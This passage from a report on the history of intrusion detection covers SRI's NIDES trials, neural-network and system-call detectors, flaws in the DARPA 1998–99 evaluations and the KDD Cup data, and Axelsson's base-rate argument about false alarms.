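The final report gives a false positive rate of 1.3%. SRI had set the thresholds so that 1% of each program's past records would exceed them, so the result mainly confirms that thresholds based on old data roughly held for new data. The rate may be somewhat optimistic, because the researchers adjusted the settings after seeing results on the same two weeks of records. The report does not specify whether the rate includes the four programs they dropped.

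The detection rate is less certain because the 130 chances came from only five records, each judged against 26 profiles. Anderson and colleagues cautioned that five records were too few for definite conclusions and might not be typical. They would have liked 50 records from each masquerading program. The two programs also used the computer heavily, which set them apart from the small utilities they posed as.

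To get more data, the researchers tested each of the 26 programs against the profiles of the other 25. At the stricter of the two alarm thresholds, 16 of the 26 profiles flagged at least half of the records from other programs, but two flagged fewer than 15% on average. Most programs were indistinguishable from at least one other. Profiles for groups of similar programs did worse than individual ones, because a profile broad enough to cover a group also accepted more records from programs outside it.

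### NIDES at user sites

SRI distributed 30 copies of the NIDES Beta release in May 1994, many of them to US government agencies. Some recipients complained that it was slow. The cause was that NIDES created a profile entry for each different file a user opened, and in the records these recipients sent in, individual users had opened between 100,000 and 300,000 different files in four days. In one of SRI's tests, the Beta release needed more than 120 hours to process four days of data from a single computer, so it could not have kept up with that machine in real time. SRI then changed the program to hold new files on a temporary list until they recurred, and the next release processed the same data in five and a half hours.

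Between the first release and the Beta, SRI also increased the number of rules that could raise an alert from 21 to 39. The new rules included ones for suspicious file transfers, suspicious commands from remote machines and the shortening of log files. SRI taught a four-day course for ten users in August 1994, and the sessions on rules were the most popular.

By then the FBI trial had moved to a different kind of data, the transaction logs of an FBI database application. SRI adapted NIDES to read these logs, wrote special rules and statistical settings, and installed several versions at FBI headquarters for evaluation. The final report does not give the outcome.

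Anderson and colleagues completed that report in May 1995. They called the software mature but described its trial in working environments as the next step. They wrote that SRI could learn where its methods had succeeded and where they needed improvement only through such a trial. They offered to correct false alarm problems at individual sites by adjusting the statistics, the rules or the resolver. They also asked for a testbed on which to compare NIDES with other security tools, a systematic survey of known Unix weaknesses from which to write more rules, and an extension to network traffic. SRI had begun this line of research in the early 1980s and by 1995 still had no operational evaluation to report.

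### Neural networks

Other researchers wanted a program that would learn a user's habits without a statistician choosing the tests. A neural network is a program made of many simple connected units that learns from examples by adjusting the strength of the connections.

Hyperview (1992) used such a network to predict a user's next command from the previous ones. A command that differed from the prediction could be a sign that someone else was typing. Hyperview placed the network between two expert systems. One supervised the training, so that the network would not learn an intruder's behaviour as normal. The other combined the network's output with a search for known attacks and decided whether to raise an alarm.

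Only the network was fully working when the designers published their results. They tested it on 6,550 commands from one anonymous user of a Unix workstation, training it on half of the sequence and then running it on the whole. According to Ryan, Lin and Miikkulainen, in *Intrusion Detection with Neural Networks*, it predicted the next command correctly about 80% of the time, and the actual command was among its three likeliest guesses about 90% of the time. The test measured how predictable one person was, partly on data the network had already seen, and involved no intruder. At that accuracy, about one ordinary command in ten would still fall outside the three guesses, so the alarm would depend on how well the expert system handled unexpected commands. Some versions of the network were also unstable, for reasons the designers could not fully explain.

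Ryan and colleagues, who presented their system at the NIPS machine-learning conference in 1997, thought Hyperview put too much emphasis on the order of commands. Their program, NNID, looked only at how often a person used each command in a day. At the end of the day, it tried to identify the user from that day's activity, and it raised an alarm if the result was unclear or didn't match the name on the account.

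The test took place on a computer used by ten people in a research group at the University of Texas at Austin. The researchers collected 12 days of logs, or 89 user-days, and counted the uses of the 100 most common commands. They trained the network on eight days and tested it on the other four, repeating this with four different random divisions of the data. It identified the right user 93% of the time, so the false alarm rate was 7% per user-day. Every false alarm involved the same person, who used the computer so rarely that he had only three days of data. The researchers thought that more data would fix this case, but that any system would have some users who appeared too rarely to profile.

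The researchers also reported a detection rate of 96%, but they had no real intrusions to test. Instead, they generated 100 random patterns of commands, drawing each value from the range found in the real data. The network rejected 63% of these as belonging to nobody and attributed each of the other 37% to one of the ten users. The researchers reasoned that an attribution would match the account the intruder had broken into only one time in ten, and that the mismatch would raise an alarm the other nine times. They therefore counted 3.7% as missed and the rest as detected.

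Ryan and colleagues called this a "suggestive measure" and acknowledged that they could not produce a representative sample of intrusions. A real intruder does not pick commands at random, and a colleague misusing an account might behave much like its owner. The false alarm rate is more informative because it came from real behaviour, though it is based on only 24 user-days in each division. On a computer with 300 daily users, a 7% rate would mean 21 false alarms a day. The researchers expected the rate to be hard to keep low with more users, because the network would have to make finer distinctions between them.

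### Sequences of system calls

Stephanie Forrest, Steven Hofmeyr and Anil Somayaji of the University of New Mexico looked for something more regular than human behaviour. In work first published in 1996 with Thomas Longstaff, they profiled individual programs, as SRI had done in Safeguard, but in much finer detail. To open a file, read data or start another program, a program must make a request to the operating system, known as a system call.

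Their method records the system calls a program makes in normal use and stores each short sequence of consecutive calls. If the stored sequences are three calls long, the record "open, read, read, close" contains two of them, "open, read, read" and "read, read, close". When the program runs later, the detector looks for sequences that are not in the store. Many unfamiliar sequences suggest that an attacker has made the program do something it does not normally do. The researchers compared this to the immune system, which distinguishes the body's own cells from foreign ones.

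In the first experiments, the normal patterns of standard Unix programs appeared stable, and the method detected several common intrusions through mail and printing programs. A mail program repeats a limited set of tasks, so its normal behaviour is easier to learn than a person's. The method misses an intruder who logs in with a stolen password and uses ordinary programs in the ordinary way, because this causes no unusual sequences.

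### The drift towards signatures

Despite this work on learned profiles, research prototypes came to rely more on written descriptions of attacks. Axelsson's survey classifies 20 systems by detection method.

| Year of publication | Anomaly detection only | Both methods | Signature or other policy rules only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1988 to 1990 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| 1991 to 1998 | 0 | 6 | 8 |

The count exaggerates the change somewhat. Axelsson's policy-based category includes a few systems that list permitted behaviour and flag everything else, and his 20 systems do not include NNID or the work on system calls. Most researchers also still believed a good detector needed both methods. But newer projects put more of their effort into rules.

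Signatures had also improved. USTAT, a 1993 prototype, described an attack by the changes it made to the state of the computer rather than by the exact commands used. One description could therefore cover several variants that a simple text match would have missed. USTAT still could not recognise a masquerader who did nothing else wrong.

One practical reason for the shift, Axelsson suggested, was that experiments on anomaly detection rarely show conclusively which intrusions it would catch. A developer can test a signature by running the attack it describes. Testing an anomaly detector requires a fair sample of all the intrusions that might occur, and neither SRI nor the Texas group had one. He added that the developers of signature systems had not studied the question well either.

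He found equally little research on the security officer, including how many reports one person could handle. He warned that a false alarm rate of 0.5% could mean 5,000 alarms, which implies a million harmless events. Computers of the time could easily produce that many. One machine in SRI's speed tests generated 1.6 million audit records in five days. If a detector had wrongly flagged 0.5% of them and repeated alarms had not been merged, that computer alone would have caused about 1,600 false alarms a day.

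## The first public tests and their flaws

In 1995 SRI asked for a testbed to compare its detector with others. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the US military's research funder, soon paid for one. MIT's Lincoln Laboratory built it and evaluated DARPA-funded detectors on it in 1998 and 1999. Other researchers reused the test data for years, so its flaws affected much more than the original tests.

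### Why DARPA wanted a test

Few earlier studies had compared several detectors under the same conditions. According to Lippmann, Haines and colleagues in *The 1999 DARPA Off-Line Intrusion Detection Evaluation*, two early studies used four types of attack against a single machine. A 1999 magazine comparison of ten commercial products did not measure false alarms on normal traffic.

False alarms were a main concern for the programme. Cunningham, Lippmann and colleagues (1999) wrote in *Host-based Bottleneck Verification Efficiently Detects Novel Computer Attacks* that systems searching traffic for text typical of attacks could raise hundreds of false alarms a day. Lippmann and colleagues considered that too expensive even for a detector that caught most attacks. Lippmann (1999) presented the goal as cutting false alarms by a factor of 100 to 1,000 while detecting more attacks.

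### A simulated air force base

Real traffic contains private mail and passwords, and staged attacks can disrupt working computers. *Evaluating Intrusion Detection Systems without Attacking your Friends* (1999) describes Lincoln Laboratory's solution, an isolated network that simulated the fictional Eyrie Air Force Base and its connection to the internet.

Fewer than 20 real computers simulated thousands of machines and hundreds of users. Programs acting as secretaries, programmers and managers sent mail, browsed the web, moved files and logged in to other computers. People did the tasks that were too complex to automate. The team matched the traffic's volume, mix of services and variation over the day to measurements from a small Air Force base.

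It then launched four main kinds of attack. Probes scan a network for weak points, and denial-of-service attacks make a computer or service unusable. In a remote-to-local attack, an outsider gains access to a machine on which they have no account. In a user-to-root attack, an ordinary user gains administrator privileges.

In 1998 six research groups received seven weeks of training data with the attacks labelled, then two weeks of unlabelled test data. The 1999 evaluation covered 18 systems from eight groups. Its training data spanned three weeks, two of them free of attacks so that anomaly detectors could learn normal traffic. The two test weeks contained 201 attacks of 58 types, 40 of them new. Lincoln Laboratory also added a Windows NT machine, attacks from inside the base, and stealthy versions of old attacks, such as probes slowed down to avoid detection.

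### Scoring and results

For the 1999 test, each group returned a list of alerts with the time, the victim's address and a score for how certain the detector was. Lincoln Laboratory counted an alert as a detection if it named the right victim during an attack or within 60 seconds of it. The laboratory judged each system only on the attacks it was designed to detect. The main result was the highest detection rate a system reached with no more than 10 false alarms a day.

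In 1998 the best systems detected about 80% of known denial-of-service and remote-to-local attacks but fewer than 25% of new ones, even when allowed many false alarms. They detected more than 60% of both known and new probes and user-to-root attacks. The 1999 evaluation put more emphasis on new attacks. The best system in each category detected on average 72% of known attacks and 19% of new ones. Every system missed all instances of ten of the 58 attack types.

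Lippmann and colleagues gave totals for four of the better systems.

| System | Method | Attacks it should have detected | Attacks detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert-1 | Written rules, network traffic and audit records | 169 | 85 (50%) |
| Expert-2 | Written rules, network traffic and audit records | 173 | 81 (47%) |
| DMine | Data mining, network traffic | 102 | 41 (40%) |
| Forensics | Automated reasoning, nightly scan of files | 27 | 15 (56%) |

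Expert-1 appears to be EMERALD, in which SRI combined the statistical methods of NIDES with attack signatures. A neural network that analysed sequences of system calls, the kind of data Forrest's group had introduced, detected all 11 user-to-root attacks on the Solaris machine. The two expert systems also detected all 11, but the neural network needed no signatures. Eleven attacks on one machine are too few to establish how well the neural network would work elsewhere.

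The groups then examined their errors. Many detectors had missed attacks because they had no rule for them, because their rule for probes caught only fast ones, or because they ignored the relevant network service. In *Testing Intrusion Detection Systems*, McHugh noted that the researchers had been told to work on methods rather than complete sets of signatures, so they could have fixed many of these misses easily. He found the groups' explanations for false alarms less encouraging. They attributed the alarms to the normal variability of traffic and to the overlap between normal and hostile traffic, and these problems may be a limit of the methods themselves.

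Lincoln Laboratory also tested its own detector on the 1998 data. It flagged any user who gained an administrator's powers without using one of the few programs that legitimately grant them. It detected more than 80% of 22 attacks and raised no false alarms in about 4,600 harmless sessions. Cunningham and colleagues called the result unofficial because some of the detector's developers had been in contact with the team that made the data. The sample was also too small to show that the detector would raise no false alarms in daily use. If the true false alarm rate were 0.065%, there would still be about a 5% chance of seeing none in 4,600 harmless sessions, but a site with 20,000 sessions a day would have 13 a day.

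### McHugh's critique

McHugh, of Carnegie Mellon University, focused on the 1998 network data. He considered the evaluation the only large-scale attempt at an objective comparison, but his main objection was that Lincoln Laboratory had published no evidence that its simulated traffic would cause false alarms at the same rate as real traffic. The published comparisons covered features such as the word statistics of mail messages and how often users ran particular programs, which have little to do with what sets off a detector.

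Real internet traffic also contains a lot of harmless but abnormal packets. Badly written software sends malformed ones, and some faults cause floods that look just like an attack. McHugh found no sign that the simulation included these packets. A detector tested without them will probably raise fewer false alarms than it would in use.

The simulated network also carried little traffic, averaging between 9 and 51 kilobits per second on the four days McHugh sampled. One university building with about 100 workstations averaged about 500. The limit of 10 false alarms a day was therefore easier to meet on the simulated network than it would have been in that building.

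The attacks were also atypical. The 1998 data contained 114 user-to-root attacks and only 64 probes, although probes were by far the most common hostile activity that real sites reported. An overall detection rate therefore depended on a mix of attacks that no real site would see. Three computers received 85 of the attacks in the test data, so a participant could have reduced false alarms by ignoring most of the other machines, though McHugh did not accuse anyone of doing this.

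McHugh also questioned the confidence scores. Lincoln Laboratory wanted graded scores so that it could draw a full ROC curve, even for detectors that only match patterns. The organisers suggested that a detector could report an attack with a score of 0.5 after seeing two of its four steps. McHugh compared this to reading "acbd" and declaring with 50% confidence that it was "abcd". Such a score is not a probability unless someone has measured how often partial matches turn out to be attacks.

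DARPA had set a target false alarm rate of 0.1% without specifying what it was a percentage of. The 1998 evaluation counted sessions, but the 1999 evaluation reported only false alarms per day, so nobody could check its results against the target.

McHugh concluded that the false alarm results deserved little weight until someone validated the background traffic. The poor results on new attacks are much more reliable because they hardly depend on that traffic, but McHugh thought researchers could have obtained them with far less effort.

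### A detector that should not have worked

Mahoney and Chan (2003), in *An Analysis of the 1999 DARPA/Lincoln Laboratory Evaluation Data*, tested McHugh's suspicion. They built a detector that, in their words, "could not possibly work". It read only one byte of the packet that opens a connection. It recorded the values of that byte that occurred during training, then raised an alarm at any new value during the test.

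They used the first two weeks of data to find promising bytes, trained the detector on the attack-free third week, and tested it on the two weeks of the official evaluation. The best version looked at the third number in the sender's internet address. It detected 79 of 177 attacks (45%), with 43 false alarms in ten days. The top four systems in 1999 had detected between 40% and 55%.

Mahoney and Chan then mixed in traffic from a real university server and repeated the test.

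| Part of the packet examined | Simulated traffic: attacks detected / false alarms | Mixed traffic: attacks detected / false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Sender's address, third number | 79 / 43 | 0 / 0 |
| Sender's address, fourth number | 71 / 16 | 0 / 0 |
| Time-to-live counter | 24 / 4 | 5 / 43 |
| Window size, first byte | 15 / 2 | 7 / 112 |
| Destination port, first byte | 4 / 0 | 4 / 1,664 |

The sender's address had worked as a sign of attack on the simulated base because attackers' addresses were usually unfamiliar. Only 29 remote addresses opened connections there during the attack-free weeks. The real server received connections from 24,924 addresses, and 53% of them appeared only in the second half of the data. New visitors are normal on a public web server, so an unfamiliar address there is almost no evidence of an attack.

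The time-to-live counter, which limits how many routers a packet can pass through, also revealed attacks. Hostile packets often arrived with a counter one lower than that of normal packets, even when both had the same source address, apparently because Lincoln Laboratory had generated the attacks and the background traffic on different physical machines.

The simulated traffic was also too tidy. Its web requests named five kinds of browser or other client program, while the real ones named 807. About 0.02% of real packets of two common types had checksum errors, but the simulated packets had none. Some of these differences have other causes, because the real traffic came from one university department and was mostly recorded in 2002, when software had changed. But the 45% detection rate does not depend on that comparison, because a program with no information about attacks matched the leading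 systems on the official test data alone.

The leading systems may not have relied on the same clues. Rule-based systems look for specific attacks, and neither critique examined the audit records in detail. The finding matters most for detectors that learn what normal network traffic looks like, because they can rely on such clues without their designers noticing. Mahoney and Chan first noticed the problem in their own detectors. They recommended adding real traffic to the simulation, and found that five anomaly detectors then caught fewer attacks, but for more plausible reasons.

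### Lincoln Laboratory's side

Lippmann and colleagues had stated many of the limits themselves. Their report on the 1999 evaluation lists the simple network, small number of victim machines, steady low-volume traffic and lenient scoring. They warned readers not to misinterpret the low false alarm rates, and planned to check those rates by running a few of the best systems on live traffic.

Unlike live traffic, the simulated data could be given to anyone. By the time of the 1999 report, more than 90 sites had downloaded some or all of the 1998 data, which they used to develop commercial and research systems and to train analysts. MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *DARPA Intrusion Detection Evaluation* describes the tests as the field's first formal, repeatable and statistically significant ones. Before them, developers who reported detection rates had almost always chosen both the attacks and the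 data. Axelsson drew on the 1998 results in his work on false alarms.

Participants disagreed about the value of the exercise. Several told McHugh that much of their progress came from the programme, especially its data. Others said they had spent between a third and a half of their effort on the evaluation for little benefit. Lippmann and colleagues saw no need to repeat the tests until developers had improved their systems. *Extending the DARPA Off-Line Intrusion Detection Evaluations*, by Haines, Rossey and Lippmann, describes the work that followed, including LARIAT, a testbed meant to make such tests easier to run.

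### The KDD Cup data

For a contest at a 1999 data mining conference, Salvatore Stolfo and others converted the network traffic in the 1998 data into records, one for each connection. Each record has 41 features, such as the number of failed logins or of recent connections to the same machine, and a label that marks it as normal or as a particular attack. Researchers could then treat intrusion detection as an ordinary classification problem in machine learning, without needing to understand network traffic.

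In *KDD-CUP-99 Results*, Elkan (1999) announced 24 entries and reported a problem with the test labels. According to *Results of the KDD'99 Classifier Learning Contest*, only nine entries scored better than a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each new record the label of the most similar training record. The winner's main advantage was on remote-to-local attacks, of which it recognised 1,360 and the nearest-neighbour classifier recognised 95. These attacks made up 5.2% of the test set, or about 16,000 records, so even the winner missed more than 90% of them.

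Ten years later, Tavallaee, Bagheri and colleagues found in *A Detailed Analysis of the KDD CUP 99 Data Set* that most of the records were exact copies of others.

| | Records | Distinct records | Copies removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training set, attacks | 3,925,650 | 262,178 | 93% |
| Training set, normal | 972,781 | 812,814 | 16% |
| Test set, attacks | 250,436 | 29,378 | 88% |
| Test set, normal | 60,591 | 47,911 | 21% |

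Most of the copies come from denial-of-service floods, which send huge numbers of nearly identical connections. Two kinds of flood account for over 71% of the test set, and they are easy to detect by other means. A classifier that recognises them gets most of the test right, even if it misses the rare attacks in which someone takes control of a computer. The copies can also lower a classifier's score. One standard method scored only 65% on the full test set, largely because it misclassified one very common record.

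To measure how easy the data were, Tavallaee and colleagues trained seven standard methods three times each on random samples of 50,000 records. All 21 classifiers correctly labelled 98% of the training set and 87% of the test set. Many published studies had drawn both their training and test records from the training set. Because that set contains so many copies, a classifier evaluated this way is often tested on records identical to those it was trained on, and 98% accuracy does not require an especially good method.

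Even without the copies, the high proportion of attacks in the test data can make a classifier look better than it is. About 80.5% of the test records are attacks, so a program that labels everything an attack scores 80.5% accuracy with a detection rate of 100%. It is useless because its false alarm rate is also 100%.

Tavallaee and colleagues found that papers often reported a detection rate of 98% and a false alarm rate of 1%. The table applies those rates to the KDD test set and to the 111,000 connections, including about 300 known attacks, that the Network Security Monitor analyzed at UC Davis in 1990.

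| | KDD Cup test set | UC Davis network |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 250,436 | 300 |
| Harmless connections | 60,591 | 110,700 |
| True alarms (98% of attacks) | 245,427 | 294 |
| False alarms (1% of harmless connections) | 606 | 1,107 |
| Accuracy | 98.2% | 99.0% |
| Precision | 99.8% | 21% |

The detector is the same in both columns, and its accuracy is slightly higher at Davis. But on the KDD data almost every alarm is real, while at Davis about four in five are false. Accuracy on the KDD data alone therefore doesn't show whether a security officer could use the detector. The Davis column also relies on the optimistic assumption that rates measured on simulated traffic would hold on a real network.

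Tavallaee and colleagues began their study because of this gap between papers and practice. Few commercial products used anomaly detection in 2009, and practitioners still considered it immature. In *Exploring discrepancies in findings obtained with the KDD Cup '99 data set*, Engen, Vincent and Phalp observed that published results on this data set also disagreed with one another, although researchers had used it for nearly a decade.

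### Replacements with faults of their own

Tavallaee and colleagues released a corrected version, NSL-KDD. They removed the duplicate records, then kept few of the records that all 21 classifiers had labelled correctly and nearly all of those that most had got wrong. The new test set has 22,544 records. It separates good classifiers from bad ones more clearly, but its proportions reflect how hard the records were for those 21 classifiers rather than how common they are on a network. Tavallaee and colleagues acknowledged that some of McHugh's objections still applied, and defended NSL-KDD as a way to compare methods when few public data sets existed. The KDD data do avoid one flaw of their source, because none of the 41 features uses the packet fields in which Mahoney and Chan found artefacts.

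Fraunhofer FKIE, a German research institute that catalogues intrusion detection data, notes that the original download of NSL-KDD is gone and that an unofficial copy circulates instead. NSL-KDD is a resampled version of a contest data set that came from a simulation of a 1998 air force base.

The University of New Brunswick, where NSL-KDD originated, later produced CICIDS2017, a widely used dataset with more recent attacks and traffic. *Troubleshooting an Intrusion Detection Dataset* (Engelen, Rimmer and Joosen, 2021) found errors in how its makers generated traffic, grouped packets into connections, computed features and labelled attacks. The corrections rebuilt or relabelled more than 20% of the original records.

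## Why most alarms are false when attacks are rare

For most of the 1990s, hardly anyone studied how low a detector's false alarm rate must be for its alarms to be worth answering. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, calculated this rate for a small site and concluded that false alarms, rather than missed attacks, limit what a detector can do. Axelsson's longer article of 2000 compared the required rate with results from real systems.

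### Axelsson's calculation

Axelsson imagined a site with a few tens of workstations, a few servers and a couple of dozen users. With detailed logging, it could produce about 1,000,000 audit records a day. He assumed two attempted intrusions a day, each affecting ten records, an estimate from an earlier study of the traces that intrusions leave in the logs of SunOS, a version of Unix. He treated every ten records as one event, which gives 100,000 events a day, two of them intrusions. The base rate is therefore 2 in 100,000.

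He then applied Bayes' rule, as in the medical example. The table gives the results for several pairs of rates.

| Detection rate | False alarm rate | True alarms a day | False alarms a day | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 in 100,000 | 2 | 1 | 66.7% |
| 70% | 1 in 100,000 | 1.4 | 1 | 58.3% |
| 100% | 1 in 10,000 | 2 | 10 | 16.7% |
| 70% | 1 in 10,000 | 1.4 | 10 | 12.3% |
| 100% | 1 in 1,000 | 2 | 100 | 2.0% |
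| 70% | 1 in 1,000 | 1.4 | 100 | 1.4% |

Better detection barely helps because there are only two intrusions a day to find. Raising the detection rate from 70% to 100% adds 0.6 true alarms a day. The false alarms come from the other 99,998 events, so their number can range from one to many thousands. Axelsson wrote that once the false alarm rate reached even 1 in 1,000, nobody would care when the alarm went off.

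Axelsson also calculated the chance that an event which raises no alarm is harmless. That chance is close to 100% for any reasonable detector, but only because intrusions are so rare.

Axelsson expected the problem to get worse because faster computers would produce more audit data, while intrusions probably would not increase at the same rate. The data did grow, and Heberlein (2007), in *Statistical Problems with Statistical-based Intrusion Detection*, reported that one workstation produced about 5 million audit records on a typical day, five times Axelsson's figure for a whole site. But a more detailed log may also hold more records of each intrusion, so the base rate need not fall as fast as the log grows.

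### How strong the evidence must be

With a detection rate of 70% and a false alarm rate of 1 in 100,000, an alarm multiplies the odds of an intrusion by 70,000. A multiplier of about that size is needed to raise odds of 1 to 49,999 to slightly better than even. The medical test multiplied the odds by only 99.

A detector can supply such strong evidence only if intruders behave differently enough from legitimate users. Helman and Liepins (1993), in *Statistical foundations of audit trail analysis for the detection of computer misuse*, modelled computer activity as the output of two random processes, one for legitimate use and one for misuse. They proved that the difference between the two processes limits the accuracy of any detector. If an intruder is only 100 times as likely as a legitimate user to produce a certain kind of event, an alarm on that event cannot multiply the odds by more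 than 100, however good the software is. A piece of text that occurs only in one attack program might justify a multiplier of 70,000, but a login at three in the morning would not.

Real detectors can fall far short of this limit. Helman and Liepins found that accuracy generally improves with more training data and a careful choice of what to measure. They also proved that finding the best set of measurements is, in general, too hard to compute exactly, so designers must use rules of thumb.

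### Comparison with measured systems

In 2000 Axelsson set the required performance at 70% detection with 1 false alarm per 100,000 events, and plotted published results against it. He used the most favorable figure wherever a source gave a range, and he had to estimate some values because the sources gave no numbers. He also rescaled the DARPA results, which were based on an assumed 66,000 events a day, to fit his site.

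| System | Source of the results | Result against the requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Wisdom and Sense, which learned its own rules | Helman and Liepins | False alarm rate at least 10 times too high |
| Frequentist detector, which flags rare combinations of values | Helman and Liepins | False alarm rate at least 10 times too high |
| Two weaker DARPA systems | Lincoln Laboratory | False alarm rate at least 10 times that of the best DARPA system |
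| Best DARPA system | Lincoln Laboratory | Close |
| RIPPER, a rule-learning program, on system calls | Warrender, Forrest and Pearlmutter | Close, with almost no false alarms at lower detection rates |
| Hidden Markov model, a statistical model of sequences, on system calls | Warrender, Forrest and Pearlmutter | Close |

Several systems had false alarm rates 10 to 1,000 times too high. Axelsson estimated that between 1 in 10 and 1 in 1,000 alarms from such a system would be true. Wisdom and Sense, the Los Alamos system of the 1980s, had a rate at least ten times too high, which means ten or more false alarms a day at the small site in Axelsson's estimate. Helman and Liepins's frequentist detector missed the requirement by a similar margin, even though, according to Axelsson, they had claimed it was close to the best possible under the circumstances.

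Axelsson concluded that anomaly detection might have a long way to go, and that the case of signature detection was less clear. This conclusion depends on his classification, which did not count the system-call detectors as anomaly detectors. At least some of them learned a program's normal behaviour, which makes them anomaly detectors as this report uses the term. They were also tested better than the rest, because most of their data came from computers in ordinary use. The results therefore count against learned profiles of people's behaviour or of general activity more than against anomaly detection as a whole.

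The good result for the best DARPA system is harder to trust. It came from simulated traffic, and Axelsson could not examine the data because of US export restrictions. Detection rates fell sharply on new attacks but false alarm rates did not rise, so he suspected that the organisers had varied the attacks between training and test but not the harmless traffic. A detector that treated too narrow a range of traffic as normal would then have looked better than it was.

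In 1999 he had doubted that even signature detection could catch at least half of intrusions with only 1 false alarm in 100,000. Some commercial products he had seen contained improvised patterns that new but harmless traffic could easily set off. He softened this view after making the comparison, and stressed that proving detectors could not meet the standard would take as much work as proving that they could.

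### The Safeguard figures

In SRI's Safeguard study of disguised programs, NIDES made 101 detections in 130 chances (78%) with a false positive rate of 1.3%. By the same arithmetic, an alarm with those rates multiplies the odds of an attack by about 60. That is useful evidence, but about a thousand times weaker than Axelsson requires.

At Axelsson's base rate of 2 hostile events in 100,000, about 1 alarm in 840 would be true. The site in his example would have about 1,300 false alarms a day and one or two true ones. If 1 event in 100 were hostile, about 38% of alarms would be true.

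SRI also set a stricter alert threshold, which it expected a program's own normal records to exceed only 0.1% of the time. At that threshold, Anderson and colleagues detected 62 of the 130 masquerading records, or 48%. If the false alarm rate had stayed at 0.1%, an alarm would have multiplied the odds of an attack by nearly 480. At Axelsson's base rate, about 1 alarm in 106 would be true. That is eight times better than at the looser threshold, but the detector would miss more than half of the masquerading records.

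These figures are only illustrative, because Safeguard used a different unit. Each of its records summarised a complete run of a program, whereas Axelsson treated ten entries in an ordinary log as one event. SRI estimated that an ordinary log would need tens or hundreds of entries to describe one run. If a run corresponded to 100 entries, Axelsson's site would have 10,000 runs a day. If two of them were hostile, NIDES would raise about 130 false alarms a day, and about 1 alarm in 85 would be true.

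### Choosing and grouping events

Comparisons between detectors can go wrong in the same way. Heberlein, who had worked on the Network Security Monitor at UC Davis, compared two imaginary products that each detect 85% of attacks. Product A judges each run of a program and has a false alarm rate of 0.1%. Product B judges each system call and has a rate of 0.001%, which looks 100 times better. But an average run makes 200 system calls, so B has 200 chances to raise a false alarm for each one A has, and it raises twice as many. If one run in 50,000 is an attack, 1.7% of A's alarms and 0.8% of B's are true.

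Very small units of analysis also lead to requirements that look impossible. Heberlein considered a department with 200 workstations, each producing 5 million audit records a day, and about four previously unknown attacks a year. To detect 85% of those attacks with no more than 999 false alarms for each real one, the department would need a false alarm rate of about 1 in 100 million records. Heberlein considered this unrealistic, and pointed out that even checking such a rate would take more than a few tens of millions of records. But this rate allows about nine false alarms a day across the department, which an officer might well manage. The rate is so low mainly because Heberlein counted each of the department's billion daily records as a separate decision.

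Axelsson accepted that his scenario fits short attacks better than masqueraders, who may use a stolen account for days. Suppose a masquerader accounts for 1,000 of the 100,000 events in that scenario, the base rate of 1 in 100 used above. With Safeguard's rates, the officer would receive about 780 true alarms and 1,290 false ones. All the true alarms concern one person, so the higher precision does not reduce the officer's work if each alarm needs a separate answer. A detector can avoid these repeated alarms by grouping records before it decides.

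Grouping the alarms by account would help much more. With 24 equally active users, each innocent account would have about 54 false alarms a day and the stolen one about 800 alarms, so the officer would see at once where to look. But this assumes that false alarms spread evenly over the users. Often they do not, and an innocent account that regularly produces hundreds of them looks much like a stolen one. In the Texas test of the neural network NNID, every false alarm involved the same person. SRI had to leave four programs out of its final detection test because they set off too many false alarms.

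SRI's researchers also thought their test was too strict in requiring NIDES to catch every record. They believed NIDES would do better if it only had to decide whether a whole stream of records contained a masquerader, but they had too few masquerading records to test this.

### Repeated alarms

Several alarms about the same user should be stronger evidence than one. If each alarm independently multiplied the odds of an intrusion by 60, two would raise the chance of one at Axelsson's site from 1 in 50,000 to about 7%, and three to about 81%, so waiting for more alarms could make a mediocre detector a good one.

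False alarms about one user are rarely independent. A person who starts a new project may behave unusually for weeks. If a harmless user who has set off one alarm has a 50% chance of setting off another, the second alarm can at most double the odds that the user is an attacker. During Safeguard's tests, a program called ccom began behaving differently partway through the data, and its scores stayed high afterwards. Counting each of those alarms as fresh evidence would have made a harmless program look almost certainly hostile.

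*Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* calculates how long an organisation should wait for further signals before acting against a user. Acting on every alarm wastes money on innocent users, while ignoring every alarm makes the detector useless. The best policy is difficult to apply in many organisations, so the article also gives a simpler one that looks only a short way ahead. In simulations, the simpler policy did better than rules often used in practice, such as acting after a fixed number of alarms. Real savings would depend on how well the simulated alarms matched the correlated ones that users actually cause.

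### Watching fewer things

A detector can also raise the base rate by ignoring most activity. Suppose that 1% of the events at Axelsson's site involve programs with special privileges, and that both daily intrusions affect those programs. A detector that watches only these events has a base rate of 2 in 1,000 instead of 2 in 100,000. With Safeguard's rates, about 11% of its alarms would be true instead of 0.1%, and it would raise 13 false alarms a day instead of 1,300.

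The system-call method of Forrest's group benefited from a similar restriction. In *Intrusion Detection using Sequences of System Calls* (1998), Hofmeyr, Forrest and Somayaji monitored privileged programs rather than everything users did. They recorded each program's normal behaviour by running as many of its ordinary functions as possible and by tracing its use on a live system.

A narrow detector misses attacks outside its scope, so it can have excellent precision and still miss most intrusions. Its detection rate means little without a statement of which attacks it covers. Signature detection involves the same tradeoff in a more extreme form, since each signature matches one kind of attack.

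### The cost of checking an alarm

Axelsson's calculation treats all alarms alike, but some take much longer to check than others. A signature alarm can identify the attack and the flaw it exploits. The administrator can then use other databases to find out whether the target has that flaw and where to get the fix. An anomaly alarm may show only that a program did something unusual.

Heberlein imagined an anomaly detector that never raises a false alarm. When it reports unusual behaviour in a web browser, the administrator still has to work out which of perhaps hundreds of flaws is involved and whether the attack succeeded. A medium-sized network may run dozens or hundreds of different programs, and few administrators know all of them well. If nearly all the alarms are also false, administrators have little reason to spend hours on any one of them.

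The designers of Wisdom and Sense had tried to make this work easier. Vaccaro explained that for each anomaly, the program showed which data had triggered it, which rules the activity had broken, what related activity had come before, and what values would have looked normal. Even so, Proctor described the reports as hard to interpret in his comparison of the early systems.

Checking false alarms also takes time from other security work, such as installing patches, removing the accounts of people who have left, or training users. Heberlein concluded that a detector could make a site less secure if it took too much effort away from prevention. At Axelsson's site, the 1,300 daily false alarms implied by Safeguard's rates would take 325 hours to check at 15 minutes each, so one officer could check only a few.

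### How many false alarms people accept

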